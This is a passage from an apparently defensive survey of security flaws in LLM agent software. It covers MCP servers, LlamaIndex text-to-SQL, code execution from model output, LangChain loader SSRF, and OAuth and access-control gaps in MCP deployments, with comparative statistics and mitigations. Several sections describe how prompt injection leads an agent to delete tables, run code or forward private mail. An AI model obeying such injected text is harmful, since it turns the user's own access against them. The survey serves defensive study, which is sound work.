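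### Some flaws can be reached with or without a model

A yes-or-no label also hides cases in which the attacker has a choice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 24 confirmed flaws in MCP software among the CVEs disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026. Most of the 119 records it started with had nothing to do with the protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip design and other fields.

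Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git had one of these flaws because it passed some arguments to Git without checking them properly. An attacker who controlled the connecting software could supply a harmful argument directly, while one who controlled only a document could use prompt injection to make the model supply it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025.

He et al. describe server flaws like this one as exploitable without an LLM, which makes them conventional. Ma et al., however, count a flaw in another MCP server, mcp-markdownify-server, as model-dependent because they think the attack relies on the model's choice of tool or arguments. It may not be possible to tell from the code alone whether such a flaw depends on the model. An attacker doesn't need the model if the server accepts connections from anyone, but the model may be the only practical way in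 if the server runs on a developer's laptop and only the developer's own agent can reach it.

This ambiguity limits how precise any estimate can be. It matters less for the fix, because checking arguments properly protects a server against both attackers.

### Estimates from other samples

In *SoK: Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 529 flaws reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects, from training frameworks to chat interfaces. Their sample is broader than that of Shen and colleagues but narrower than that of Ma and colleagues. Of the 529 flaws, 28 (5.3%) were labelled CWE-1426. This probably undercounts model-dependent flaws, since people who file reports can label the same mistake as code injection.

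Gomez-Rangel and colleagues call a flaw "LLM-specific" if the damage affects the model's operation or its data. Three of their 21 application advisories qualify. One exposed an access token for the program that ran the model, another exposed users' chats, and the third exposed a key to a model provider's service. All three had a conventional cause, missing or inadequate access control. None of them would count as LLM-specific under Ma and colleagues' definition.

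| Source | Test | Flaws that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Attack involves prompts, retrieval or the model | 82 of 221 | 37.1% |
| Shen and colleagues, narrower count | Listed cause mentions model output | 63 of 221 | 28.5% |
| Shifat and colleagues | Annotators applied the prompt injection label | 18 of 100 | 18.0% |
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues, applications only | Damage affects the model or its data | 3 of 21 | 14.3% |
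| Wang and colleagues | CWE label for unchecked AI output | 28 of 529 | 5.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Model must act for the attack to work | 41 of 2,888 | 1.4% |

The 18% from Shifat and colleagues has a margin of error of about six percentage points, because they sampled 100 of 260 advisories. It also leaves out related risks. Their counts of overlapping labels imply that about 29 of the 100 advisories were labeled with prompt injection, improper output handling or excessive agency. Some of those 29 may describe flaws that don't depend on a model, since excessive agency includes overly broad permissions.

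A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of published flaws in popular agent software depend on the model. For AI software as a whole, the share is a few percent at most. The first figure is the relevant one for developers securing an agent, and the second for maintainers of general machine-learning libraries.

Two opposing biases affect the estimated share of agent flaws that depend on the model. Researchers have built tools specifically to find model-dependent flaws, which raises the share. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues note that one of these tools, LLMSmith, led to 13 CVEs. But some maintainers don't accept that such flaws are vulnerabilities, which lowers the share because rejected flaws are less likely to reach a database. LlamaIndex's developers, for example, told one reporter that SQL flaws generally don't qualify for a CVE under the project's policy.

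### Mistakes that recur across samples

The next table compares the main types of flaw in the three samples that report them in enough detail. One advisory can have several CWE labels, so Shifat and colleagues' percentages are upper limits for the labels shown.

| Mistake | Shen and colleagues, 221 flaws | Wang and colleagues, 529 flaws | Shifat and colleagues, 295 advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection into code, commands or queries | 70 (32%) | 100 (19%) | 76 labels (26%) |
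| Path traversal | 39 (18%) | 130 (25%) | 18 labels (6%) |
| Missing or faulty access control | 35 (16%) | 61 (12%) | Not in the ten most common labels |
| Cross-site scripting | 20 (9%) | 33 (6%) | 19 labels (6%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 (9%) | 25 (5%) | Not in the ten most common labels |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 3 (1%) | 27 (5%) | 22 labels (7%) |

The injection figure for Wang and colleagues includes the 28 flaws labelled as unchecked AI output. Their access-control figure is approximate because it is the sum of the counts for individual labels, which doesn't quite match the published total for the category.

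These samples aren't fully independent. Shen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both searched the CVE catalogue over overlapping periods, so they probably counted some of the same flaws. Huntr also supplied 397 of the 597 candidates that Wang and colleagues reviewed by hand, so one platform's rules and payments influenced what they found. Comparing Wang and colleagues with Shifat and colleagues is more informative because one sample ends in October 2024 and the other begins in January 2025, so they should share few records.

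Injection is the mistake that recurs most consistently. It accounts for a large part of all three samples and remains common in newer kinds of software. Command injection and remote code execution make up 11 of the 24 MCP flaws that He and colleagues confirmed. Injection is also the type of mistake in which the model matters most, because text written by a model can reach a command or a query as easily as text typed by a user.

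The evidence that path traversal recurs is almost as strong, although its rank varies. It is the most common type in Wang and colleagues' sample and accounts for five of the 24 MCP flaws. Its figure in the advisories may be low partly because of labelling. Wang and colleagues combined five CWE labels for path traversal, and the most general one covered only 43 of their 130 cases. Shifat and colleagues list only that general label.

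Reporters also split access control mistakes among many labels, including those for a missing login, a missing permission check or excessive privileges, so no single label ranks high even if the mistakes are common as a group. When Shen et al. and Wang et al. grouped the labels, access control made up more than a tenth of each sample. It also accounts for about five of the 21 application advisories that Gomez-Rangel et al. examined. Cross-site scripting makes up a smaller but steady share throughout.

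The application advisories are a partial exception to this pattern. Server-side request forgery was the most common flaw, with six advisories, followed by cross-site scripting with five. SQL injection and path traversal had one each. The sample is small, and all 21 advisories came from ten of the 89 applications that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues selected, but it suggests that a chat interface that fetches web pages for its users has a different main weakness from an agent that runs code.

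Unsafe deserialisation is rare in agent applications but more common in samples that include programs for training or running models, because those programs load large files made by other people. Among the inference frameworks, the most common problems were denial of service, with 10 of 29 advisories, and remote code execution, with seven. Memory errors were also frequent in the frameworks but did not appear in the applications.

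A few projects can dominate a sample, as PraisonAI does in Costa's counts. In Wang and colleagues' data, four of the 75 projects account for about a third of the flaws (178 of 529). vLLM alone accounts for 18 of the 29 framework advisories. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide.

The severity of the flaws varies more across these collections than their type does. The share rated high or critical is 52% in the advisories that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied, about 65% in the larger GitHub collection, 74% in the agent applications and 87.5% in the MCP software. Some of this spread may reflect what people choose to report, since a new technology attracts researchers looking for dramatic results.

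None of these datasets extends past February 2026, so they miss most of that year's surge in disclosures, which Lbath and colleagues measured. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) provides a partial update from one large project. It classifies 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can control through messaging apps.

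About half of the advisories concerned two conventional parts of the system: the gateway, which authenticates and connects the other components (25.7%), and the code that receives messages from outside (25.3%). Only 2.3% concerned the context window, the text that the model reads. This figure doesn't measure how many advisories depend on the model, because an attack that begins with prompt injection can exploit a flaw recorded under another component.

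The ranking also changed quickly as more people examined the project. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the component that decides which commands the agent may run had the most flaws, with 46 (24.2%). By April, 77 flaws had been found in it, but it had dropped to third place, with 16.4% of the total.

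## How does a model's output end up running as code or a database query?

A missing check between the model and its tools is the most common cause of flaws in popular agent applications. It accounts for 52 of the 221 flaws that Shen and colleagues studied. All 52 were among the 68 flaws in tools.

A database runs any valid query that its account permits, and a Python interpreter runs any valid code. Web developers have learned to distrust what users type, but they can easily mistake a model's reply for the application's own work because it comes from a service they chose, in a format they asked for. The reply depends on everything the model has read, which may include a stranger's text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) accordingly treats LLMs as a new source of untrusted input for operations that were already dangerous.

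*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic study of the pattern. Its scanner, LLMSmith (2023), found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely.

### From a question to a deleted table

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, has a feature that turns plain English into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The flaw CVE-2024-23751 affects five of its components. Shen and colleagues traced the flow of data through one of them:

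1. A user types a question, such as what each product's total sales were.
2. The software inserts the question into a prompt template, along with a description of the database's tables and the name of the SQL dialect. The user controls only the question.
3. The model replies with a query. For the sales question, this is a harmless one that only reads data.
4. A parser extracts the query from the reply.
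5. The software runs the query on the database and collects the results.

Nothing between the fourth and fifth steps checks what the query does. If the user asks to delete a table, the model may write a valid deletion command, and the software will run it. The template tells the model to use only the tables listed in the prompt, but the software doesn't enforce that instruction, and a command that deletes a listed table would comply with it anyway.

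*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to know any SQL, because the model translates plain-language requests into queries. A filter that looks for SQL commands in the user's question would therefore miss many attacks.

OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The score is for a case where an attacker can reach the feature over a network without logging in, and can then read, change and delete data. Those conditions hold if a deployer puts the feature on a public website and connects it to a database account with broad permissions. The same attack would do almost no harm in LlamaIndex's own tutorial, where the database is a six-row table of cities held in memory.

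Public databases differ on whether this is a vulnerability. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-2JXW-4HM4-6W87* (2024), rates it critical, gives 0.9.35 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. The security company Snyk published an advisory, *SQL Injection* (2024), then revoked it, noting that the behaviour was "deemed not a vulnerability". LlamaIndex's developers took a similar view, leaving safe use to the people who build on the framework.

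LlamaIndex still offers its text-to-SQL feature. Its *Text-to-SQL Guide (Query Engine + Retriever)* warns that running arbitrary SQL can be a security risk, and suggests restricted roles, read-only databases and sandboxing. The advisory's version range is therefore a poor guide to safety, because a scanner that compares version numbers would pass a newer release that still runs queries written by the model.

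### Why parameterised queries don't solve this

The standard fix for SQL injection is to use parameterised queries, which work by keeping the command separate from the user's value, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

This fix suits CVE-2024-11958, a flaw in LlamaIndex's document retrieval. The developers wrote all of the query except the user's search text, so sending that text separately from the query should have prevented the injection.

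In text-to-SQL, the model writes the query instead of the developer. The model's output determines whether to read or delete data, which tables to use and which rows to select, and all of these choices are part of the command. The software could have the model supply values, such as a city's name, separately, but this wouldn't stop a command that deletes a whole table, because that command contains no such values.

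A developer could restore the protection by writing a fixed set of queries and limiting the model to choosing one and filling in the values. That would suit a chatbot that looks up orders, but not an analyst, who wants to ask questions the developer didn't anticipate.

### What would have limited the harm

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested four safeguards for text-to-SQL software. They used LangChain and GPT-3.5 to add a chatbot to a bookshop application, then tried seven attacks against each safeguard. Some attacks came from the chatbot's user, and others from text already in the database, such as a product review.

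| Safeguard | Attacks stopped, of 7 | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | 4 | Doesn't stop users reading each other's data | Negligible delay; the chatbot can't change records |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the user's own rows | 2 | Doesn't stop changes to data | About 2 milliseconds; the developer must specify the tables and conditions |
| Loading the user's data into the prompt in advance | 2 | Doesn't stop changes to data | Under 1 millisecond to load; longer and more expensive prompts |
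| A second model that checks query results | 2 | Makes mistakes and is open to injection itself | About 0.4 seconds, or 8 to 20% |

A read-only database account would have stopped the table deletion in the LlamaIndex case. Both LlamaIndex's guide and LangChain's documentation recommend using one. The application keeps a separate connection with more permissions for its other work, so only the chatbot loses the ability to write. A chatbot with a read-only account can't update a delivery address, but a developer could give its account permission to change a single table.

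The database account's permissions can affect more than access to data. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12909* (2025) describes an SQL injection flaw in a LlamaIndex add-on for financial questions. An attacker could use a built-in PostgreSQL feature to go from running queries to running code.

Read-only access doesn't protect privacy, because a query can copy every customer's email address without changing any data. Permissions in Pedro and colleagues' design apply to whole tables, so the chatbot can read either all of the customer table or none of it. Query rewriting solves this. Before the database runs the model's query, the software replaces each sensitive table in it with a filtered version that contains only the current user's rows. A query for every customer's email address then returns only the current user's address.

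This works well when each row has a clear owner. It is less useful to a manager who needs totals across all customers, because the filter would have to let the manager's account see every row.

The four safeguards together stopped all seven attacks, but Pedro and colleagues had designed those attacks themselves and didn't test an attacker who knew about the safeguards and adapted to them. One attack used text in the database to falsify the chatbot's answer. Only the second model stopped it, and Pedro and colleagues call that safeguard a partial mitigation.

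*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes keeping the query results away from the model, so that malicious text in the database can't influence it. But the agent can then no longer judge whether the data answer the user's question, or write a better query if they don't.

User approval would not have helped in the LlamaIndex case if the attacker was the person asking the question, because that person would approve the deletion. It could help when text in the database diverts an honest user's request, or when the model makes a mistake. But *Design Patterns* notes that an SQL agent appeals to people because they can use it without knowing SQL. Many users therefore couldn't tell a good query from a bad one. The software could ask for approval only before a query that changes data, and describe the effect in ordinary words. An administrator could also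 review such queries, though the user would then have to wait.

### Five routes from output to harm

Ma and colleagues found five routes in their 41 model-dependent flaws, including database queries. In the most common route, which accounts for 20 of the flaws, the software runs code or formulas that the model wrote. Frameworks often do this for arithmetic, because a model that does a calculation poorly may still be able to write code that performs it.

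One example is CVE-2025-46725 in Langroid, an agent framework. Its document-answering agent let the model write a calculation as part of a query plan, and the software passed that calculation to a function in pandas, a data-analysis library. The developer may have expected only a formula, but the function could also run commands, so an attacker who influenced the model could take over the computer.

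Developers can't easily list every dangerous thing that code might do, as LangChain's repeated patches to a similar component showed. The usual alternative is to run the code in a container, a common form of sandbox. Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't practically start a container for every session, and that a container offers little protection when an agent's job is to make lasting changes, such as editing a database. They add that someone must still decide whether the code inside may connect to the internet.

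Shen and colleagues suggest splitting broad tools into narrower ones. A data-analysis agent, for instance, could have separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts, so the charting tool would not need network access. The agent would be less flexible, since it could do only what its developer had provided for.

Generated queries account for seven of the 41 flaws. In CVE-2024-12911, a LlamaIndex component that answers questions about JSON data ran the model's SQL in SQLite, a small database engine. According to MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), an attacker could use prompt injection to create files on the server or stop the service. The developers fixed this with a SQLite feature that blocks particular actions, such as opening another database file, but allows ordinary reads.

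Ma and colleagues also had an AI repair tool try to fix this flaw. It wrote a filter that searched the query for dangerous keywords, so the filter also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. SQLite's own check avoids this problem because it acts on what the query would do.

In another seven flaws, the model chose a tool or filled in its arguments. Ma and colleagues give the example of mcp-markdownify-server, the MCP server whose classification is open to dispute. These flaws can be hard to fix because the model may be calling a legitimate function in the normal way. Software can check whether a file lies inside a permitted folder, but it can't easily determine whether the user wanted the agent to open it.

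Four flaws arose when software displayed the model's output. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that puts HTML, the code of web pages, into its replies without removing scripts. CVE-2024-3402 is a published case of this in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface. Its display component could remove scripts, but the developers had turned that feature off.

The fix switched the protection back on at the point of display, so it covered every message. An AI repair tool instead added a check to the code that converts messages, but that check missed messages that reached the screen another way. As with the SQLite flaw, the successful fix put the check where the dangerous action happened.

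The last three flaws were in software that parsed the model's reply. CVE-2025-9141, for example, allowed remote code execution through the part of vLLM that extracts tool calls from the output of Qwen3-Coder models. Checks inside the tools run too late to stop such attacks, because the parser handles the output first.

The repair tests suggest that flaws involving generated code are among the easier types to fix. The most successful combination of tool and model, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of 20 code flaws but only 2 of 7 query flaws, 2 of 7 tool-choice flaws and 1 of 4 display flaws. Ma and colleagues think this is because code flaws usually involve one obvious dangerous function, whereas in the other types it is less clear where the check belongs. The numbers are small, and repairing a known flaw is easier than having to notice it first, as a developer must.

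### When the harmful content comes from a website

Harmful content can also enter through the material an agent retrieves, without the model writing anything. For example, LangChain's sitemap loader reads a sitemap, which is a file that lists a website's pages and sometimes other sitemaps. The loader follows those sitemaps too, fetches all the listed pages and adds them to the agent's reference store.

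According to Shen and colleagues, the loader did not limit which addresses it fetched, so an attacker who controlled a sitemap could list a page on the internal network of the company running the agent. The loader would fetch the page from inside that network, and users could later retrieve the page's contents by asking the agent questions. A sitemap that listed itself could also keep the loader running until it crashed.

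The loader needs a rule about where it may connect. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't help, since the sitemap contains only addresses and the loader isn't a model. The rule is also much easier to write than a test for malicious text, because software can compare an address with a list of permitted domains and refuse private network addresses. However, the loader then can't collect legitimate pages from other sites unless the developer allows those sites too.

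LangChain added a setting that restricts the sitemap loader to the sitemap's own domain. According to VulnCheck's *langchain-community SitemapLoader Does Not Apply restrict_to_same_domain to Nested Sitemap Index Entries*, the loader applied the restriction to pages but not to further sitemaps. A server could therefore still fetch internal addresses with the setting on. OSV's *CVE-2026-72848* (August 2026) covers versions of langchain-community up to 0.4.2.

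Another LangChain loader, which follows links from page to page, had a similar flaw earlier. OSV's *CVE-2023-46229* (2023) records that it could move from an external site to an internal server. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) reported that the loader still downloaded pages from other domains even when the setting meant to prevent this was on.

The sitemap loader uses the same function to fetch pages and further sitemaps. The developers put the domain check earlier, in the code that handles pages. A check inside the fetching function would have covered both.

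## Do developers control who can use an agent and its tools?

Controlling access takes two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, for example by asking for a password or a secret key. Authorisation determines what that caller may do. If a shop's support agent makes every customer log in but lets any customer look up any order, it has authentication but lacks authorisation.

A missing access check does more damage in an agent than on a news site, where it lets strangers read articles. Anyone who reaches an agent's tools can use whatever access the developer gave those tools, such as a database account or a shell on the server. The attacker can call a tool directly without going through the model, so the attack needs no prompt injection. Checking the tool's arguments may not stop the attack, since the tool is doing what its developer wrote it to do.

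### Access control in the 2026 advisories

Of the 347 AI advisories that Costa counted for the first half of 2026, 12% concerned missing authorisation, 8% missing authentication, and 9% flaws that let one user reach another user's files, chats or other objects. Together these make up 29%, or slightly less if some advisories carry two labels. Path traversal accounted for 12%, server-side request forgery for 9% and code injection for 8%.

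Costa compared them with 160 advisories for web applications and frameworks such as Django. Cross-site scripting was the most common flaw in that group (15%), followed by information exposure (11%), server-side request forgery (8%) and path traversal (6%). None of the three access-control types is on that list. The AI flaws were also more severe, with 71% rated high or critical, compared with 40% for web software. Costa attributes this to AI developers opening their products to the network before they had worked out who should be allowed to do what.

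That may be true mainly of a few products. PraisonAI and Open WebUI, a chat interface, accounted for 198 of the 347 advisories (57%), and Costa didn't recalculate the profile without them. The 29% figure is also well above the 16% in Shen and colleagues' older sample and the 12% in Wang and colleagues' older sample. Search methods could explain some of the difference, since scanners that trace untrusted input tend not to detect missing permission checks.

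### What the MCP rules require

Developers' habits are easier to study in MCP because it has written rules on access and thousands of servers that researchers can count. It is also widely used, with downloads of its development kits passing 400 million a month in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional, so a developer can put an MCP server on the internet, let anyone use it and still comply. If a networked server supports authorisation, it should use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Servers that run on the user's computer should instead take their credentials from that computer's settings.

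Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant that needs a document from a company's file store:

1. The assistant sends a request to the file store's MCP server without any credential.
2. The server refuses, and its reply identifies the authorisation server, the service that issues credentials for the file store.
3. The assistant identifies itself to that service, and the user logs in and approves the access.
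4. The service issues a token, a temporary credential that is valid only for this file store.
5. The assistant repeats its request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and covers the action.

The last check is mandatory for servers that support authorisation. Without it, a malicious server that received a user's token could use that token at another service. For the same reason, an MCP server must not forward a caller's token to anyone else. The assistant "should" also ask only for the permissions it needs, but this is not mandatory.

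According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, did not require authentication because developers designed it for tools on their own machines. The March 2025 version added rules based on OAuth and recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign up with an authorisation server automatically (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Authorisation was still optional, and the OAuth rules applied only to implementations that supported authorisation, although Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from that version on.

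In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) began to require clients to name the server they want a token for. The July 2026 changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) stop clients from reusing one authorisation server's credentials with another. They also deprecate dynamic registration, which the specification had first recommended 16 months earlier.

Supporting authorisation is still optional, but the rules for developers who support it have become much stricter. Developers who followed the March 2025 recommendation now have to replace part of their work, although the older method remains available for compatibility.

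### How many servers let anyone in

Zhou and colleagues looked for MCP servers in FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent the opening message of an MCP session to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. When they checked 100 of these by hand, 99 were real MCP servers. They found that 3,233 of the 7,973 (40.5%) offered their tools without authentication, while 29% relied on a fixed token or key and 30.5% used OAuth.

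*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew candidate servers from eleven sources, including package registries and website certificates. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them, and 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or key, so the 91.8% were not necessarily all open. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.5%. Only one of Padilla's scans counted servers whose tools needed no credential, and it found 106 of 464 (22.8%).

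Padilla's method also over-sampled servers with weak access control. The scanner confirmed a server only if the server accepted its opening message, and set aside those that returned an authentication error. According to Padilla's ethics statement, testing covered only servers reachable without authentication. The 414 servers therefore exclude many that reject unauthenticated clients at the opening message, so 91.8% is too high an estimate for all MCP servers.

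Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, read code instead of contacting live servers. The study obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and searched it for signs of open network access, such as a line that switches authentication off. The search flagged 9.57% of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan then checked 42 flagged cases by hand and judged 30 correct, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%.

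| Source | Servers examined | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No authentication | 40.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No OAuth | 69.5% |
| Padilla, third scan | 464 live servers | Tools that need no credential | 22.8% |
| Padilla, tested servers | 414 live servers | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | Signs of open network access, corrected for false alarms | 6.8% |

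The figure from code is much lower mainly because its denominator includes the many registered servers that run only on the user's own computer, where a stranger on the internet can't reach them. Code also doesn't show how a deployer has set a server up. A company may run an open server behind its own login page, or expose one that its developer meant for a laptop.

The gap between 22.8% and 40.5% is harder to explain, especially as Padilla's selection should have raised the lower figure. Some servers may show their list of tools to anyone but require a key to use them, and the two studies could have classified these servers differently. The scans suggest that roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the MCP servers visible on the internet are open. Neither scan covers servers on private company networks.

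### How many open servers are meant to be public

Some servers have good reason to be open, such as one that searches a product's published documentation. None of these studies counted how many there are. The official Model Context Protocol guide, *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, strongly recommends authorisation when a server handles users' data, needs their consent or must record who did what. A documentation search does none of these, and a login would only discourage people from using it.

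Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations that appeared to hold no sensitive data. They don't report how many they examined, so we can't calculate an exact share. One server, which a company had intended for internal use, was clearly open by mistake. Anyone could use it to query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The flaw received a CVE. If 1% of the 3,233 open servers were like this one, there would be about 32 of them.

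A demonstration server can be dangerous even if it holds no data. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication. A stranger could use such a tool to take over the machine, and perhaps to reach other machines on the same network. The count is based mostly on the tools' names and descriptions, so it may include some that run in a sandbox or accept only a few harmless commands. One server can offer several such tools.

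Many open servers disappear quickly, as you would expect of brief experiments. Three days after Padilla's third scan, 193 of its 464 servers (41.6%) were no longer reachable, but this was true of only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical (22%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the most dangerous servers are less likely than others to be short-lived tests.

Padilla blames default settings more than careless developers. MCP servers first ran as local programs, and the operating system kept outsiders from reaching them. According to Padilla, a standard setup command now creates a networked server with no login, and popular hosting services then give it a public address. Kraishan likewise traces most of the exposure to a few lines that recur in templates and frameworks.

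Both recommend that the development kits require authentication unless the developer deliberately turns it off. That would protect developers who never thought about access, but those who want a public server would have to take an extra step. It would do little for servers already online unless their developers update them.

### Flaws in servers that ask for a login

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth. Every one had at least one flaw, and they found 325 in all.

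The 119 servers are not a random sample of the 2,428 OAuth servers. The researchers started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because their software could register with those automatically. They then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, and 316 servers they couldn't test because of strict company access controls. That step probably excluded some of the best-protected servers.

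Flaws of this kind are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth services, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. The particular flaws are therefore more informative about MCP than the finding that all 119 were flawed.

The most common flaw, in 114 servers (95.8%), concerned the return address. After a user logs in, the browser carries a one-time code to an address that the program gave when it registered, and the program exchanges the code for a token. These servers let an unknown program register any address, so a user who approved a deceptive login request could send the code to an attacker. Seven of the study's nine CVEs were for this flaw. The suggested fix is an allowlist of return addresses.

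Developers could have made this mistake while following one of the early rules. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol required a return address to be either on the user's own computer or on a secure website, which an attacker can set up as easily as anyone else.

In 81 of the servers (68%), the authorisation server didn't properly enforce PKCE, a check that makes a stolen code useless to anyone except the program that started the login. The same March 2025 version made PKCE compulsory for clients, but an attacker's program can leave it out, so the check protects users only if the server requires it. In the earlier test of ordinary services, 43% of those that supported PKCE could be made to skip or weaken it.

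Zhou and colleagues think many developers implemented only the parts of OAuth their server needed to connect, and left out the parts that protect users. That is plausible, because a server without these protections still works in a demonstration, and a developer who tests only whether login succeeds would not notice that they are missing.

### What a valid login leaves open

OAuth records consent once, when the user approves access. Dissanayaka points out that an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined. In OWASP's mail example, an injected instruction tells the agent to forward private messages. The agent's request would carry a valid token from a logged-in user, so it would pass authentication. Authorisation would stop the attack only if the token didn't allow sending mail.

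MCP's rules let an agent start with few permissions. If it later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server can refuse and name the missing permission, and the agent's software can then ask the user for it. This helps if the user reads the request and wonders why a summary requires permission to send mail, but not if the user approves requests out of habit.

Huang and colleagues, whose study Zhou and colleagues summarise, found that MCP servers commonly store the authorisation from the first user's login and reuse it for later calls, so other callers get that user's access.

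Input validation, which checks that a request has the right form, can't replace access control. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 8,401 valid MCP projects, including 8,060 servers, from six online marketplaces. Python servers generally validated input with the pydantic library and TypeScript servers with zod, while Go and Rust developers had to write the checks by hand.

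The official guide's example uses the zod library to require that an addition tool receive two numbers. A similar rule could require that an order number be a whole number, but it would also accept another customer's order number. The library can't determine who owns an order, so developers have to write that check themselves, whatever programming language they use.

### Servers that change after someone has reviewed them

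Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, built a tool that automatically examines MCP servers, as a careful user might before installing one. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries but ran the tool only on those from the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere. It found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. The 833 flawed servers are 1.2% of all those collected, but a larger share of those the tool examined.

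A review like this covers the server as it was on one day. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registered servers that had published more than one version. Just over half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since edits to the description were by far the most common kind.

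The more worrying cases are 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host. The protocol wouldn't notify someone who had already installed one of them. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious and expects most were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Takeovers are a realistic concern. Li and Gao found that configuration examples on one registry, mcp.so, could expose server owners' secret tokens. Registries could also keep links to abandoned accounts on sites such as GitHub. An attacker could then claim the old account name and take over the listing.

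Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that the typical review was out of date on the day it was done. This overstates the problem, because many same-day changes are probably publishers correcting a new listing before anyone has installed the server. Still, a quarter of these servers first changed more than six days after publication, when people could already have been using them.

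None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains the definitions of a server's tools, which are the names, descriptions and arguments that the model reads when it chooses what to call. The operator of a remote server can change these definitions, or the code behind the tools, without publishing a new version. According to Li and Gao, desktop programs such as Cursor and Claude Desktop fetch the latest descriptions when they reconnect to a server, so the model may read text that nobody has reviewed.

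Servers with at least one silent change had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that developers with loose working habits produce both the changes and the flaws. The changes themselves probably don't cause the flaws.

Fixes also arrive as updates, so frequent updates are not a bad sign in themselves. In Guo and colleagues' data, developers had updated 40.9% of servers within the previous 90 days but had left 21.9% untouched for over a year. The 21.9% figure is hard to accept, because they collected their data in 2025 and MCP had existed only since November 2024, so almost no MCP server could have been idle that long. The marketplaces may have listed older projects that had little to do with MCP. In Kraishan's later census, the median project had changed its code within the previous 16 days, and recently maintained projects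 were no less likely than others to have a serious finding.

Users can partly protect themselves by pinning, which means recording the exact package and network address they reviewed and refusing anything else until they have reviewed it. Kraishan recommends pinning, and also asking users for consent again whenever a server moves to another host. Pinning works well for a server that runs on the user's own computer, although it delays security fixes. For a remote server, it locks only the address, and the operator can still change everything behind it.

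## What have reports and audits of commercial products found?

Most commercial assistants, like remote MCP servers, run on the vendor's machines, so researchers can't scan their code as they do with open-source projects. The public evidence consists of individual flaws that researchers found from outside and summaries by professional testers whom companies gave access to their systems.

A published case, like an advisory, shows that a mistake happened but not how common it is. A detailed one also shows which safeguards the vendor had built and where they failed. Testers' summaries cover many products, including some with flaws too dull to make the news. But outsiders can't check the figures, and companies that pay for tests may be more careful or more worried than others.

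Most of the groups that found these flaws also sell security products. Zenity Labs, which found two of the flaws below, belongs to a company that sells protection for AI agents. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), the report on Google's flaw, ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Aim Labs, in its answers to questions about the Microsoft flaw, says existing public guardrails don't stop such attacks and recommends its own. These commercial interests probably affect the reports' emphasis more than their basic facts, since the makers of the affected products changed them in response.

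### Five flaws in hosted products

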